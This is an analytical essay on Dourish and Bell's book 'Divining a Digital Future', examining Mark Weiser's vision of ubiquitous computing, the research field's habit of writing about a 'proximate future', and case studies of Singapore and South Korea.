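# Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell's "Divining a Digital Future" on technological mythology

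## The book and the vision it examines

*Divining a Digital Future* (2011) is a book about ubiquitous computing by Paul Dourish, a computer scientist, and Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist. Mark Weiser, a researcher at Xerox, coined the term in 1988 for computing with many small networked devices that people wear, carry and build into their surroundings, rather than with a single machine that they sit down at. By 2011 it was a research field with its own conferences, journals and university courses. Dourish and Bell ask what story about the future unites the field, and how that story compares with the computing that people already live with. They call the everyday reality "mess" and the story a "myth", meaning that it motivates work whether or not it is true.

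Much of their argument turns on one magazine article, which Weiser published in *Scientific American* in 1991.

### Weiser's article

Weiser began *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) by writing, "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." He meant a psychological disappearance, in which people stop noticing what they have learned well. Someone who glances at a street sign, for example, takes in the words without being aware of reading. Electric motors had disappeared in the same way. Around 1900, a typical workshop drove all its machines from one engine, through shafts and pulleys. Small, cheap motors later went into each tool, and then several went into a single machine, until an ordinary car contained 22 motors and 25 solenoids that drivers never thought about. Manufacturers had sold more than 50 million personal computers by 1991, but Weiser thought the computer was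 still in a world of its own, with a jargon that had nothing to do with people's actual tasks.

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers, were already familiar with the complaint that computers get in the way of work. They concentrated on the user interface, but Weiser thought the more basic problem was the idea of a "personal" computer. In his view, a powerful laptop did not help because it still fixed attention on one box, and virtual reality was worse because the goggles shut out desks, weather and other people.

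Weiser's group built replacements in three sizes. Tabs, about an inch across, corresponded to sticky notes and labels; pads, about a foot across, to sheets of paper; and boards, about a yard across, to blackboards. To work out how many a room would need, Weiser counted the objects already there. He found perhaps a hundred the size of a tab, ten or twenty the size of a pad, and one or two boards, so he aimed for hundreds of computers per room. The devices also had to detect where they were. Researchers at PARC and elsewhere were experimenting with the active badge, a clip-on computer that identified its wearer to receivers around a building, so that doors opened for the right person and telephone calls were forwarded to whichever room the person was in.

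Pads belonged to nobody in particular. Weiser called them "scrap computers" that people could pick up anywhere and leave behind, and he considered a pad a failure if its user had to carry it from place to place. The smartphone, which goes everywhere with its owner, is close to the opposite of what he wanted here.

In the article, Weiser expected suitable processors and displays by the end of the 1990s. He was less confident about software, because the operating systems of the day assumed that a computer's hardware would stay much the same while it was running. He also had doubts about networks, because a mobile device would have needed three separate kinds of connection. He believed that ubiquitous computing would gradually become the dominant form of computer access over the next twenty years, by 2011, the year Dourish and Bell's book came out. He also saw that hundreds of linked sensors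 in every room could support surveillance beyond anything earlier totalitarian states had managed, and he relied on engineers to prevent this by building in cryptography from the start.

The best-known summary of the vision divides the history of computing into three eras: mainframes shared by many people, then personal computers, then ubiquitous computing. Dourish and Bell place this passage at the head of their first chapter and credit it to the 1991 article, but it comes from a web page Weiser wrote five years later, *Ubiquitous Computing* (1996). In *Open House* (1996), an essay from the same month, Weiser defined the eras by how many people used each computer. Many people shared one computer in the first wave, from 1940 to about 1980, and each person had one in the second. In the third, many computers would serve each person. The misattribution is small, but it makes the 1991 argument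 look tidier than it was. Weiser had by then called the laptop "a transitional step", but he had not yet arranged the whole of computing into a sequence ending with his own project.

### Sal's morning

Near the end of the article, Weiser used a short story about a woman named Sal to convey what living with all this would be like. Her alarm clock detects that she is stirring and offers coffee. One of her windows shows electronic traces of the neighbours' comings and goings. At breakfast she circles a quotation in a paper newspaper with a pen that transmits it to her office. A mirror in her car shows the traffic ahead and later helps her to park. At work she shares a "virtual office" with a colleague, Joe, and they revise a paragraph together on a wall display. When she cannot remember who someone named Mary is, she finds her by searching her records of recent meetings.

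Dourish and Bell describe Sal as a mother and a Silicon Valley executive. Weiser gave her children and a job in Silicon Valley but no title, so "executive" is their interpretation. Their main observation still holds. Like the staff of Xerox's own laboratory, Sal drops in on colleagues, divides her day between writing and design, and works in an office that already has plenty of computers. The new devices replace the desktop machine without changing how work is organised or who uses computers. Dourish and Bell conclude that the scenario confines ubiquitous computing to a middle-class American setting.

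This reading is fair to the story but less fair to the whole article. When Weiser introduced Sal, he warned that extrapolating from his prototypes was like trying to predict *Finnegans Wake* from the first clay tablets, and he went on to forecast that access to computers would reach every group in society. But Sal is the only user he imagined in any detail, and later researchers who wanted a concrete image of the future had her to work from.

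### Xerox PARC

Weiser wrote that he and his colleagues thought the personal computer was a misplaced idea. He directed the Computer Science Laboratory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, and was speaking for the institution most closely associated with the personal computer, which helped make so large a claim credible. Xerox founded PARC in California in 1970, and over the next decade a small group there developed much of what people now recognise as personal computing, including workstations with overlapping windows, local networks and digital typography.

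PARC's researchers also built approximations of future equipment, installed them in their own offices and used them every day, a practice that Dourish and Bell call "time-machine research". Weiser's team did the same with tabs, pads and boards, so his article could report on working devices. That record made the forecast seem inevitable, but it showed only that PARC could build a sample of a future office and learn from working in it. It did not show whether PARC could foresee who would take up the results, or for what. Weiser himself noted that PARC invented windows and that Apple popularised them. The new prototypes did not always do what he hoped either, and by 1996 he was writing on his web page that they had "more often failed to be invisible" than succeeded.

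PARC also had a group, led by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, that studied how people actually carried out their work. It drew on ethnography, the study of a group's way of life through long observation and interpretation. Weiser credited the group with turning his attention from memory and processor speed to the situations in which people use machines. In a slide for a 1994 conference talk, he advised designers to start with the arts and humanities, including anthropology and feminist criticism, and labelled this the most important part of the talk.

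Ubiquitous computing spread during the 1990s to other companies and to universities, mostly to computer science departments, but Dourish and Bell find that the kind of work Weiser recommended has remained a small minority at the field's leading conferences. Their book is partly an attempt to carry out this part of his programme, which his successors dropped, and they are often gentler with Weiser than with the people who cite him.

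### The authors

Both authors wrote as insiders. Dourish, who grew up in Scotland, worked at EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, England. Weiser's article names him because he and two PARC researchers started experiments in which groups at distant sites drew together on linked boards, in one case across the Atlantic. By 2011 he ran an interdisciplinary research programme at the University of California, Irvine. Bell grew up in Australia, took a doctorate in anthropology at Stanford and joined the chip maker Intel, where she helped guide product development, according to *Distinguished Professor Genevieve Bell*, a profile by the Australian National University (ANU) School of Cybernetics. In 2011 she directed Intel's new Interaction and Experience Research laboratory. Dourish is still a professor at Irvine. In April 2026 Bell was a distinguished professor at the ANU School of Cybernetics,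 on study leave, according to Future Campus' *The Week That Was* (2026).

Dourish and Bell met in September 2003 at a conference sponsored by Intel, which later helped pay for the work. Their acknowledgements list grants from the Intel Research Council and Intel's Digital Home Group, alongside nine awards from the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder. They find it unsurprising that research at Xerox produced office equipment, since Xerox did its business in offices. Similar reasoning could apply to Intel, which had an obvious commercial interest in learning how people outside American offices use computers, a subject Dourish and Bell urge researchers to study. But Intel was also promoting its own technological future, called "proactive computing", and they do not exempt it from their criticism of such futures. The funding may have influenced which questions seemed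 worth asking, but it is little evidence of whether the answers are right.

### How the book came about and how it is arranged

Dourish and Bell wrote the book proposal in a hotel room in Geneva during a conference on new media. They had already been publishing on the subject for some time, and they built the book from journal articles and other pieces, several of them written with other colleagues. The most important here is "Yesterday's Tomorrows", which the two published online in 2006 and in print in 2007. Chapter 2 reuses its main argument, its case studies of Singapore and South Korea, and long passages of its text, with newer statistics. The core of the 2011 book is therefore an assessment from the mid-2000s.

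The book opens with an introduction on myth and mess, followed by three parts. In Part I, chapter 2 gives the history of the field, chapter 3 argues for bringing in social and cultural research, and chapter 4 discusses ethnography. Technology companies often employ ethnographers to find out what customers need. As Tom Wilson explains in his review of *Divining a Digital Future* (2011), Dourish and Bell resist the idea that ethnography is only a tool for this purpose, and stress interpretation and the relationship between the ethnographer and the people she studies.

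Part II has a chapter each on infrastructure, mobility and city life, privacy, and the home. Part III is a single chapter, chapter 9, which proposes a framework and an agenda for further research. Dourish and Bell call for a "ubiquitous computing of the present", a study of the computing people live with now. Wilson recommended the book warmly but thought it was too early to tell whether the framework and the agenda would succeed.

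Dourish and Bell interpret what ubiquitous computing researchers have published and compare it with studies, their own and other people's, of how technology is working out in various parts of the world. They did not carry out an ethnography of the researchers themselves, although they say that somebody should.

Dourish and Bell make three claims early in chapter 2 and return to them throughout the book. The first is that by constantly writing about a "proximate future", one just around the corner, researchers keep their goal permanently out of reach and overlook the ubiquitous computing that already exists. The second is that treating ubiquitous computing as something still to be achieved lets researchers leave present problems, such as usability, regulation and public resistance, for others to solve later. The third is that the seamless future researchers describe, in which devices and networks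 work together everywhere without visible gaps, is misleading at best, since many people value disconnection and both industry and government often gain from systems that do not fit together.

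## Myth and the future that is always about to arrive

Whether ubiquitous computing stays permanently out of reach depends partly on the kind of story its researchers tell. In their introduction, *The Myth and Mess of Ubiquitous Computing* (2011), Dourish and Bell call it a myth, but they do not mean that it is false or mistaken. They follow Vincent Mosco, a communication scholar who wrote about the myths of cyberspace in 2004. Mosco accepted that myths often contain a lie but thought that they "mean more than falsehoods or cons", because they lift people out of everyday routine and offer them something grander. For Dourish and Bell, a technical field's myths are the ideas that motivate and celebrate its work. These ideas concern what the technology can do for people, where it will go and which needs it will meet.

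A myth in this sense differs from a forecast, which turns out right or wrong, and from hype, which is exaggeration, usually to attract attention or money. Dourish and Bell judge Weiser's predictions about hardware to be reasonably accurate and even somewhat conservative, yet they still treat his article as the origin of the field's myth. A story can organise people's work whether its predictions come true, fail or go unchecked. It can also make doubt harder to voice. The field's myth seemed inevitable because it came from the centre of Silicon Valley, and a sceptic risked looking like an enemy of progress.

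Because this definition allows a myth to be true, calling ubiquitous computing a myth does not criticize it. Any large research programme probably has a similar story behind it, and Dourish and Bell find comparable ideas in cybernetics, early artificial intelligence and artificial life. Their criticism therefore needs separate evidence that this particular story led researchers to overlook things they would otherwise have noticed.

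The "divining" in the title refers to divination, the partly mystical practice of inquiring into future events. Dourish and Bell also mean the divining rod, which people use to look for hidden things, and the divine, in the sense of truths beyond the ordinary world. The rod best matches their own project, since they are looking for something they believe is already there.

### How Weiser's article makes a future look inevitable

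Dourish and Bell read Weiser's 1991 article as part manifesto and part progress report, and they show how this order makes its future seem inevitable. Weiser began with the manifesto, comparing users of personal computers to scribes who had to know as much about making ink or baking clay as about writing. A reader who accepts the comparison also accepts that something better must come. Weiser then presented photographs and reports of working tabs, pads and boards, which made the alternative look like work in progress.

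Dourish and Bell write that Weiser invoked Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Weiser did not name the law, but he wrote that processors had reached a million instructions per second in 1986 and that their speed was doubling every year. He imagined a processor that could carry out a billion operations per second by the end of the 1990s. That thousandfold increase would take about ten doublings, or until 1996 at the rate he gave, so he had allowed a few extra years. He also mentioned that some industry observers expected the growth in raw speed to level off around 1994.

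Dourish and Bell point out that Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling once engineers set out to achieve each doubling on schedule. Extrapolating from the trend hides this effort and makes the future look like something that happens by itself. The trend is good evidence of the chip industry's plans, but much weaker evidence of what people will do with the chips.

Weiser introduced Sal only after all this. Her middle-class American life stays the same while the devices around her change. Dourish and Bell observe that most futurists need a familiar frame like this, and that the frame shows what they consider normal. Readers in a corporate laboratory or a computer science department could easily recognise themselves in Sal and had little reason to ask whether people with other kinds of work or housing wanted the same things.

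Dourish and Bell's account of this sequence is persuasive, but they leave out the doubts about software and networks that Weiser raised between the hardware trends and the story. An attentive reader in 1991 would have learned that the hardware would probably arrive but the rest might not.

### The proximate future

Dourish and Bell suspect that later researchers adopted Weiser's way of talking about the future along with his technology. Typical papers contain phrases such as "We are entering a period when" or "New technological opportunities are emerging that". Dourish and Bell call this tense the "proximate future", a name that owes something to Geoffrey Bowker's book *Memory Practices in the Sciences*. Kinsley took up the term in *Anticipating ubiquitous computing* (2011) and examined the forms of knowledge and reasoning by which research and development sustain such a future.

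The tense even affects how researchers cite old work. They wrote that a certain kind of world is about to begin, just as Weiser suggested, when they could have written that people in 1991 used to expect it. Dourish and Bell connect this with the sociologist Bruno Latour's argument that scientists cite earlier work partly to recruit allies for their own. By citing Weiser, researchers placed a new project within an established programme and also postponed the future he described by ten years or more.

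Computers had changed a great deal in the meantime. In 1989, while PARC was working out its programme, Intel introduced a processor that ran at 25 megahertz, and Apple brought out a portable computer that weighed 16 pounds. The United States had about 1.6 million mobile phone subscribers in 1988. Dourish and Bell calculate that computing performance then increased about 8,000-fold in twenty years, assuming it doubled every eighteen months. That is about 13 doublings, and 2¹³ is 8,192. Doubling every two years, the rate Moore gave in 1975, would produce only a 1,024-fold increase, but that is still large enough for their purpose. They ask why researchers were still describing the same future after so much growth, and why it had not yet arrived.

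Ubiquitous computing may never be able to arrive. If researchers always define it as what comes next, it is "infinitely postponed", and it is hard to imagine them agreeing that the job is finished. Or it may have already arrived, in the mobile phones and networks of ordinary life, but in a form that researchers did not expect and so did not recognise. Dourish and Bell regard these as two aspects of one observation. Weiser's idea of the future came from a particular time and place, and the world then developed differently. Researchers who measure the present against that 1989 idea will always find it lacking, and they will tend to miss what developed instead.

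The 8,000-fold increase supports the argument less than it seems to. Weiser expected processors to be the easy part, so faster chips alone would not have brought about what he described. Someone who in 1989 wanted computers that people need not think about could also reasonably still want them thirteen doublings later, since a goal does not have to change when the means improve. And "infinitely postponed" describes the habits of later researchers better than it describes Weiser's own vision. His vision was of hundreds of computers per room by roughly 2011, so it could fail but could not be postponed indefinitely.

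### Counting the papers

Dourish and Bell support their case with two counts of papers from UbiComp, the field's annual conference. They published the first figure in the article that became chapter 2 and the others in the book.

| What they counted | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Papers oriented to a proximate future (article) | 2001–2004 | 47% of 108 papers |
| Papers oriented to a proximate future (book) | 2001–2008 | almost 40% of 108 papers |
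| Papers citing Weiser's founding articles (book) | 2001 | 40% |
| | 2002–2006 | 17% to 27% a year |
| | 2007 | 7% |
| | 2008 | 10% |

The total of 108 cannot be right for both four years and eight. *From technology prototypes to ethnographic studies* reviews 244 papers from UbiComp and its predecessor between 1999 and 2007, or about 27 a year. At that rate, four conferences would produce 108 papers, the total in the article, and eight would produce about 216. The most likely explanation is that Dourish and Bell updated the years and the percentage for the book but forgot to change the total. If 108 were correct for all eight years, 40% of it would be 43 papers, fewer than the 51 they had already found in the first four.

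If the total was 216 papers, about 86 would have had this orientation. Of these, 51 were from 2001 to 2004, leaving about 35 from the next four years, or roughly a third of the papers in that period. This is a reconstruction, but it suggests the habit was becoming less common while Dourish and Bell were writing about it.

The more serious weakness is that Dourish and Bell never explain how they decided which papers to count. They list eight examples from 2004 but do not mention a second reader. They also have no comparison group. Researchers in many fields begin by saying that their subject is becoming more important. The count shows that the habit existed, but without knowing how often chemists or economists do the same, a reader cannot tell whether 47% is unusual.

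The citation figures are more reliable, because a reference to Weiser is easy to identify, but they fit poorly with the claim that his vision persisted. In the main text, Dourish and Bell write that as many as 40% of papers cite him in some years. Their footnote shows that this happened only in the first year, and that the proportion had fallen to a quarter of that or less by 2007. They argue that even 7% or 10% is remarkable for a single vision more than fifteen years old, which is fair. Researchers may also have absorbed Weiser's ideas so completely that they no longer felt they needed to cite him. But if citation rates can fall while his vision persists, they can't show whether it persisted in any year, including 2001.

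Other evidence also suggests a change at about this time. Yong Liu, Jorge Goncalves and colleagues, in a study listed among UbiComp's *Accepted Papers*, mapped 6,858 keywords from 1,636 papers published at the field's conferences between 1999 and 2013. The papers fell into two periods, split between 2007 and 2008, and the field was increasingly concentrating on mobile devices. According to *From technology prototypes to ethnographic studies*, user studies had also become more common, but reports of large-scale use and research on how people come to accept new systems were still missing. So by the time the book appeared, some researchers had begun to move in the direction Dourish and Bell recommended, but had not gone very far.

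### Fiction, forecast and extrapolation

A year after the book came out, Stuart Reeves argued in *Envisioning Ubiquitous Computing* (2012) that HCI researchers did not know how to read documents like Weiser's. A technological vision usually mixes fiction, forecasts and extrapolations from current trends, and readers tend not to distinguish between them. This matters because people may treat a failed forecast as a broken promise, but they don't expect the events of a novel to take place. Visions also have purposes that their writers seldom state, such as marking out a new research area or persuading a sponsor to fund one.

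In Reeves's account, much of the confusion came later. In 2001 the computer scientist Mahadev Satyanarayanan published an influential paper on the challenges facing the field. It included fictional scenarios clearly modelled on Weiser's and described them as feasible "in just a few years". This turned a story into a claim about what engineers could soon build, and so into a reason to fund the missing parts. A year earlier Gregory Abowd and Elizabeth Mynatt had traced the field's progress from Weiser's article to a list of remaining challenges. Adam Greenfield's popular book *Everyware* (2006) extrapolated from trends in miniaturisation, cost and storage to a world that readers had to prepare for.

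Reeves read Weiser's original article differently, as partly an attempt to maintain his laboratory's relationship with its owner, Xerox. Weiser was writing for a popular science magazine that Xerox's managers might see, and the company was about to rename itself "The Document Company". In an article for computer scientists two years later, he concentrated on technical problems and did not elaborate on a future world. The contrast between the two articles is good evidence that he adapted the vision to his audience. The link to Xerox's business plans is more speculative, because the new name dates from 1994, three years after the magazine article, and Reeves produced no document showing that Weiser had it in mind.

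Later readers were more responsible than Weiser for turning Sal's story into a forecast, since he presented it as fiction and warned readers how little anyone could extrapolate from his prototypes. But he also made real forecasts, with dates, for displays, processors and the general spread of ubiquitous computing, and Reeves gives them too little weight. Weiser gave his future twenty years, so anyone could check it in 2011. Later researchers still expected that future but wrote that it would come "soon" or "shortly", which left no date to check it against. The proximate future in the strict sense, a future that is always still to come, is therefore more their work than his.

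Reeves also complained that Bell and Dourish, in their earlier article, criticised the effects of Weiser's vision without examining how such visions work. In the book, which he did not cite, they do analyse Weiser's rhetoric, and they connect PARC's interest in offices with Xerox's business. His point about comparison still holds. Weiser had defined ubiquitous computing against virtual reality, yet virtual reality enthusiasts in the 1980s and early 1990s had talked about the future in much the same way. They too announced a new paradigm, borrowed the imagery of the American frontier and expected success soon. One pioneer, Jaron Lanier, thought that virtual reality would eventually "shut down television". Some engineers used William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* almost as a technical manual. If two rival programmes shared these habits, Weiser's article can hardly be their only source.

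Reeves recommended that researchers treat visions more often as explicit fiction, and ask who the intended audience was, which present concerns a vision addresses, what end point it assumes and which possibilities it closes off. These questions are useful, but reading visions as fiction can excuse people who meant to predict something and attracted money and talent by doing so. Separating the parts of a vision is the sounder half of his proposal, because it lets a reader enjoy Sal's morning as a story and still check the predicted date for the processor.

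### What has changed since

Dourish and Bell counted papers at one conference and did not describe their method. In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at HCI as a whole and documented every step. They searched eleven publication venues for papers from 2008 to 2023 that used words such as "futures", "envision" or "tomorrow", and found 11,587. They kept the 2,621 that had at least 50 citations or were among the most cited 15% of their year. Four researchers then read the passages about the future in each paper's introduction, discussion and conclusion to sort the papers. They practised on seven batches of 20 papers, revising their criteria after each, until their agreement had risen from 0.51 to 0.75 on a standard statistical measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

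Sanchez and colleagues excluded 2,157 papers, many of which mentioned the future only to suggest further research. Another 259 discussed it only briefly. The inventors of a device called StickEar, for instance, simply envisioned near the end of their paper that anyone would carry it every day. The remaining 205, about 8% of the sample, discussed the future at some length, and the researchers read these in full. They recorded whether each paper recommended, explored or predicted a future, how it dealt with uncertainty, which factors besides technology it considered, and what beliefs lay behind it.

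Much of the work in these 205 papers would have been unusual in the field that Dourish and Bell described. Some researchers explored several possible futures instead of trying to predict one. In one case, they wrote an imaginary memo from a university ethics board about a social media study to draw out problems with real rules. Others worked with groups that earlier visions had left out. Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt asked students to imagine future technologies and found that they struggled to picture a world without racism, even when trying to design a utopia. Several researchers openly challenged the assumption that users everywhere resemble Western professionals, one of Dourish and Bell's main complaints about Sal.

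Other habits have lasted. Researchers still usually started from technology, even in the longer discussions, and tended to extrapolate linearly from current devices. Few looked far ahead in detail. Many referred vaguely to "the long term", but few specified a period, even of five or ten years. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that HCI has become more open and exploratory but that the narrowness Bell and Dourish identified in 2007 persists. They think Bell and Dourish's criticism may have encouraged the improvement, although the study's method could not show this.

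The review is much stronger evidence than the earlier counts, but it covers HCI in general, of which ubiquitous computing is only a part, and includes only frequently cited papers. The number of papers with extended discussions of the future began to rise in about 2012, grew fastest around 2017 and was still growing considerably in the 2020s. But Sanchez and colleagues report the number of these papers, not their share of everything published, so some of the growth may reflect a larger field.

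Their explanation for the short horizons also differs from Dourish and Bell's in emphasis. They acknowledge Weiser's influence but also point to present-day pressures: researchers need to publish quickly, funders prefer results that look feasible, and computer scientists are seldom trained to think about unintended consequences. These pressures would lead even people who had never read Weiser to focus on the near future, which may be why the habit continued after researchers stopped citing him.

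## Mess and the claim that the future is already here

Dourish and Bell argue that researchers overlooked the "mess" of computing in everyday use by writing about the near future. They use the word in two senses and do not mean it as an insult.

In the practical sense, mess is the clutter behind any working system. Dourish and Bell ask readers to imagine looking under the floor and finding cables, clamps and duct tape, and behind those the standards committees, regulators, officials and marketers. Mess also means disagreement over what a technology is and what it does. A phone network can be a business to its operator, a safety measure to a parent and a means of surveillance to a government. Engineers can fix patchy coverage by putting up more masts, but that won't settle the disagreement over what the network is for.

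### Infrastructure depends on who is looking

Dourish and Bell took much of their thinking about mess from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who argued that a thing is infrastructure only for particular people. City residents rely on the sewer without thinking about it, and to them it works the same everywhere. To the engineer who maintains it, the sewer is a workplace that varies from one spot to the next.

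Dourish and Bell (2007), in *The infrastructure of experience and the experience of infrastructure*, list nine properties of infrastructure that Star identified, including that it depends on what people installed earlier, that newcomers learn to use it as they join a community, and that people notice it when it breaks down. Workers also repair it bit by bit. This helps explain why subways and airlines are still untidy after decades of use.

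Cars in Ghana illustrate Star's idea. Jojada Verrips and Birgit Meyer studied the struggles of Kwaku, a long-distance taxi driver there, where most vehicles are second- or third-hand imports from Europe. In Europe such a car is a standard commodity, supported by a network of standard parts and services. In Ghana, owners and mechanics keep it running by customising it and improvising repairs. Verrips and Meyer were appalled at first, but gradually recognised an alternative infrastructure that suited local needs. In Star's terms, passengers can take the taxi for granted only because the driver and mechanics have to attend to keeping it running.

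The example shows that a technology can work well without working as its makers intended. It is weaker evidence that all infrastructure is messy, because it relies heavily on the contrast with a more orderly Europe. Dourish and Bell have a better example of this in the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors around the world use to record causes of death. It looks uniform, but researchers, regulators, funders and drug companies all want different things from it. People with AIDS usually die of other infections, so until the classification had a category for AIDS, the statistics barely showed these deaths, and campaigners struggled to win money for research.

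### Two uses of "always already"

Dourish and Bell use the phrase "always already" for two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that ubiquitous computing is always already embedded in a complex social setting. The internet's technical rules, for instance, came from military and academic researchers in the 1970s and early 1980s, who assumed that computers were expensive, stayed in one place and belonged to large institutions. Decades later, those rules still made it easier for organisations than for individuals to publish from their own machines. This first claim is hard to dispute, because it is hard to think of a technology that nobody designed or used in some social setting, but it is useful as a reminder to researchers to study that setting.

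The other claim is that infrastructure is always already messy. In the 2006 article behind the chapter, Dourish and Bell wrote only that infrastructures are messy. The stronger wording makes an observation about many systems sound true of all of them. It also leaves out how messy a system is. A railway that runs late once a month and one that runs late every day are both messy, but passengers experience them very differently.

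### Singapore

Dourish and Bell support the claim that ubiquitous computing has already arrived with two national cases. One is Singapore, where the National Computer Board launched IT2000 in 1992, six months after Weiser's article. The plan was to create an "intelligent island" by linking nearly every home, school and workplace. *Yesterday's tomorrows* (Bell and Dourish, 2006) reports that 92.2% of the population owned a mobile phone by December 2004 and that 73.3% of households had a computer. According to the book, 83% of households had one by 2009.

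The book is more interesting on how people used these technologies. In 1998 Singapore introduced what Dourish and Bell call the world's first electronic road pricing system. Units in each vehicle communicate by radio with collection points around the business district, large displays show the current price, and the system takes the toll from a smart card. Taxi drivers discuss with their passengers whether a route is worth the money. Within a year, individual vehicles were entering the zone less often, although public transport did not gain from the change. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government helped to set up online shrines so that Chinese Singaporeans could honour their ancestors from home during the Ching Ming festival instead of visiting crowded cemeteries. A reader of Weiser's story about Sal, the office worker in his article, would not expect either use.

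Singapore also regulated what people could see online. In late 1996 a ministry announced that it would filter all internet use through government servers to control political, religious and pornographic material, and the government blocked at least a hundred sites. Bell and Dourish write that many Singaporeans considered this appropriate, while outsiders saw further proof of a controlling state. This disagreement is one kind of mess. The evidence for local approval is thin, however. They cite a 1995 paper, which predates the announcement, and the government's own 2003 censorship review report.

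### South Korea

In 2004, Daeje Chin, a former Samsung executive who was South Korea's minister of information and communication, launched the IT839 plan. The name stands for eight services, three infrastructures and nine kinds of equipment, which were supposed to turn the country into a "ubiquitous society" within about five years. Most Koreans lived in cities, many of them in tall apartment blocks, so a company could connect hundreds of homes by running one line to a building.

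Two Korean habits did not fit the usual expectations about home and mobile computing. Gaming parlours with 20 to 200 computers flourished even as more people bought computers for the home. Dourish and Bell explain that Koreans regard the home as very private, often closed even to close friends, and prefer to socialise elsewhere. Of the roughly 16 million people who used the mobile internet in 2004, 40% used it at home and only 30% on the move.

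The article contains another figure that the book leaves out. In 2004, 86% of Korean households could connect to the internet but only 72% did, so 14% could not connect and another 14% had chosen not to. The omission is surprising because these households support Dourish and Bell's own view that technology spreads unevenly and that some people prefer to do without it.

### How much the two cases can show

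Dourish and Bell present their case studies of Singapore and South Korea as accounts of "current lived realities", but they rely mainly on government plans, official statistics and committee reports. Neither case describes a household, although Bell had done fieldwork for a project called Inside Asia between 2001 and 2003. An account of mess needs to show how people cope when a phone fails, and official figures are much less useful for that than for counting how many people own one.

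Both governments also told stories about the future. In its next plan, from 2006, Singapore's government said that technology would transform everyday life in less than ten years and promised "seamless access to intelligent technology". Dourish and Bell admit that this language echoes the proximate future, but they think the plan's milestones and clear role for government set it apart. A deadline makes the promise easier to check, but it is still a promise about the future.

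They also describe the two countries as culturally removed from Weiser's mythology. In South Korea, however, an industry association opened a Ubiquitous Dream Hall in 2005, with a refrigerator that ordered milk, and its website cited Weiser. So people in South Korea were using technology in ways Weiser did not expect while industry there was borrowing his story.

### Has ubiquitous computing arrived?

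Laid out step by step, the argument for arrival is this:

1. Weiser predicted that people would live surrounded by small networked computers.
2. People in Singapore, South Korea and many other places now live this way.
3. The technology works unevenly and serves purposes Weiser did not foresee, but all infrastructure is uneven, and people always fit technology into their own lives.
4. Ubiquitous computing has therefore arrived, and researchers failed to notice because they expected it to be clean and orderly.

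Dourish and Bell report a common objection that mobile phones have gaps in coverage and incompatible standards, so they are neither truly ubiquitous nor seamless, and the vision still lies in the future. They reply that no infrastructure is ever seamless. Seamless infrastructure is "a dream of a world that could never be realized", and people who wait for it will always have an excuse to ignore the present.

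This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection. Electricity arrived in most cities long ago, and power cuts do not change that. But Dourish and Bell do not always follow their own rule. They describe Singapore's transport technology as "almost-seamless" and write that the iPhone and similar devices "made Internet access seamless". If seamlessness comes in degrees, it is reasonable for engineers to pursue more of it and for a critic to ask how much a country has.

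The reply also does not address calm, Weiser's hope that people could stop noticing their computers. Bell and Dourish concede that actual devices are "highly present, visible, and branded", though perhaps still unremarkable to their users. By setting calm aside, they change the prediction. The equipment, or something like it, arrived without the calm that was supposed to justify it.

In the same year, Yvonne Rogers, a researcher in human-computer interaction, used calm as her standard and reached the opposite verdict. In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006), which appeared in conference proceedings that Dourish co-edited, she argued that the field's results did not come close to Weiser's world. Computers that anticipate people's needs have to work out what people are doing and why, and Rogers thought people were too varied and unpredictable for this to succeed outside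 very restricted settings. One of her examples was IBM's BlueEyes project, which aimed to build computers that could "see" and "feel". Its website listed as an achievement a television that turned itself on when someone made eye contact with it. Such a television might also turn on when someone reading a book stared into space.

Rogers also doubted that calm was worth having. She compared Sal to a Victorian aristocrat with invisible servants and asked whether people would lose the ability to plan and remember for themselves. She wanted researchers to build technology that engaged people more actively. Dourish and Bell welcome this proposal, and they grant in the book that contemporary life with computers is hardly calm. Their account of the facts is therefore compatible with Rogers's, but they disagree with her about whether a world with many devices and little calm counts as the one Weiser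 envisioned.

Six years later, Gregory Abowd, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who had spent nearly twenty years in the field, wrote in *What next, Ubicomp?* (2012) that ubiquitous computing "is here and no longer requires special attention". He cited the spread of connected devices and the state of research. He invited readers to take any paper from that year's UbiComp conference and ask whether it could have appeared elsewhere. He expected that it usually could, because the field's concerns had become those of computing in general. This test shows only whether a research area still has its own identity, since a field's papers could fit elsewhere even if the field had not changed anyone's daily life.

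Abowd also defended the proximate future. In his account, Weiser's vision excited early researchers because it was futuristic but within reach, and writing about a near future led them out of the laboratory. By the mid-1990s they could buy affordable hardware and try out their ideas in real classrooms and on real streets. Dourish and Bell complain that the focus on a near future kept researchers from seeing the world outside the laboratory as it already was. Both could be true, since a researcher can test a prototype in a real classroom and pay little attention to the technology the students already use.

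Others thought the goal was still some way off. Caceres and Friday, in *Ubicomp systems at 20* (2012), discussed what remained to be done before such systems "indeed become ubiquitous". Urquhart (2018), in *White Noise from the White Goods?*, contrasts their assessment with Bell and Dourish's, then turns to how people live with devices at home. One study he cites found that people's early frustration with smart thermostats faded and that they stopped noticing them over time, as long as the thermostats worked properly. That is close to what Weiser meant by disappearance. It suggests that calm can arrive one device at a time, after a period of annoyance, and that the question of whether ubiquitous computing as a whole has arrived is too broad to have a single answer.

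### Studying the present

If much of the technology is already in use, researchers can study it. Dourish and Bell build their proposal for a "ubiquitous computing of the present" around a remark by the novelist William Gibson: "The future is already here; it's just not very evenly distributed." People usually take this to mean that some places, such as research laboratories, get new technology before others. Dourish and Bell read three further things into it:

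- Access to infrastructure reflects power. The geographer Doreen Massey made a similar point about cities, where power affects who lives near amenities and who lives near pollution.
- People in different cultures adopt and use the same technology differently, as the Korean gaming parlours show.
- People have to find their way through uneven systems, and sometimes benefit from the unevenness. Matthew Chalmers and Areti Galani explored "seamful design", in which designers make use of gaps in a network.

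Reading Gibson's remark as a point about culture goes against the remark, which implies a single future that reaches some people sooner than others. If Koreans with computers at home still go out to play games, they are not behind Americans who play in their living rooms. They may be heading toward a different future, and a researcher who measures only how far behind they seem will miss it.

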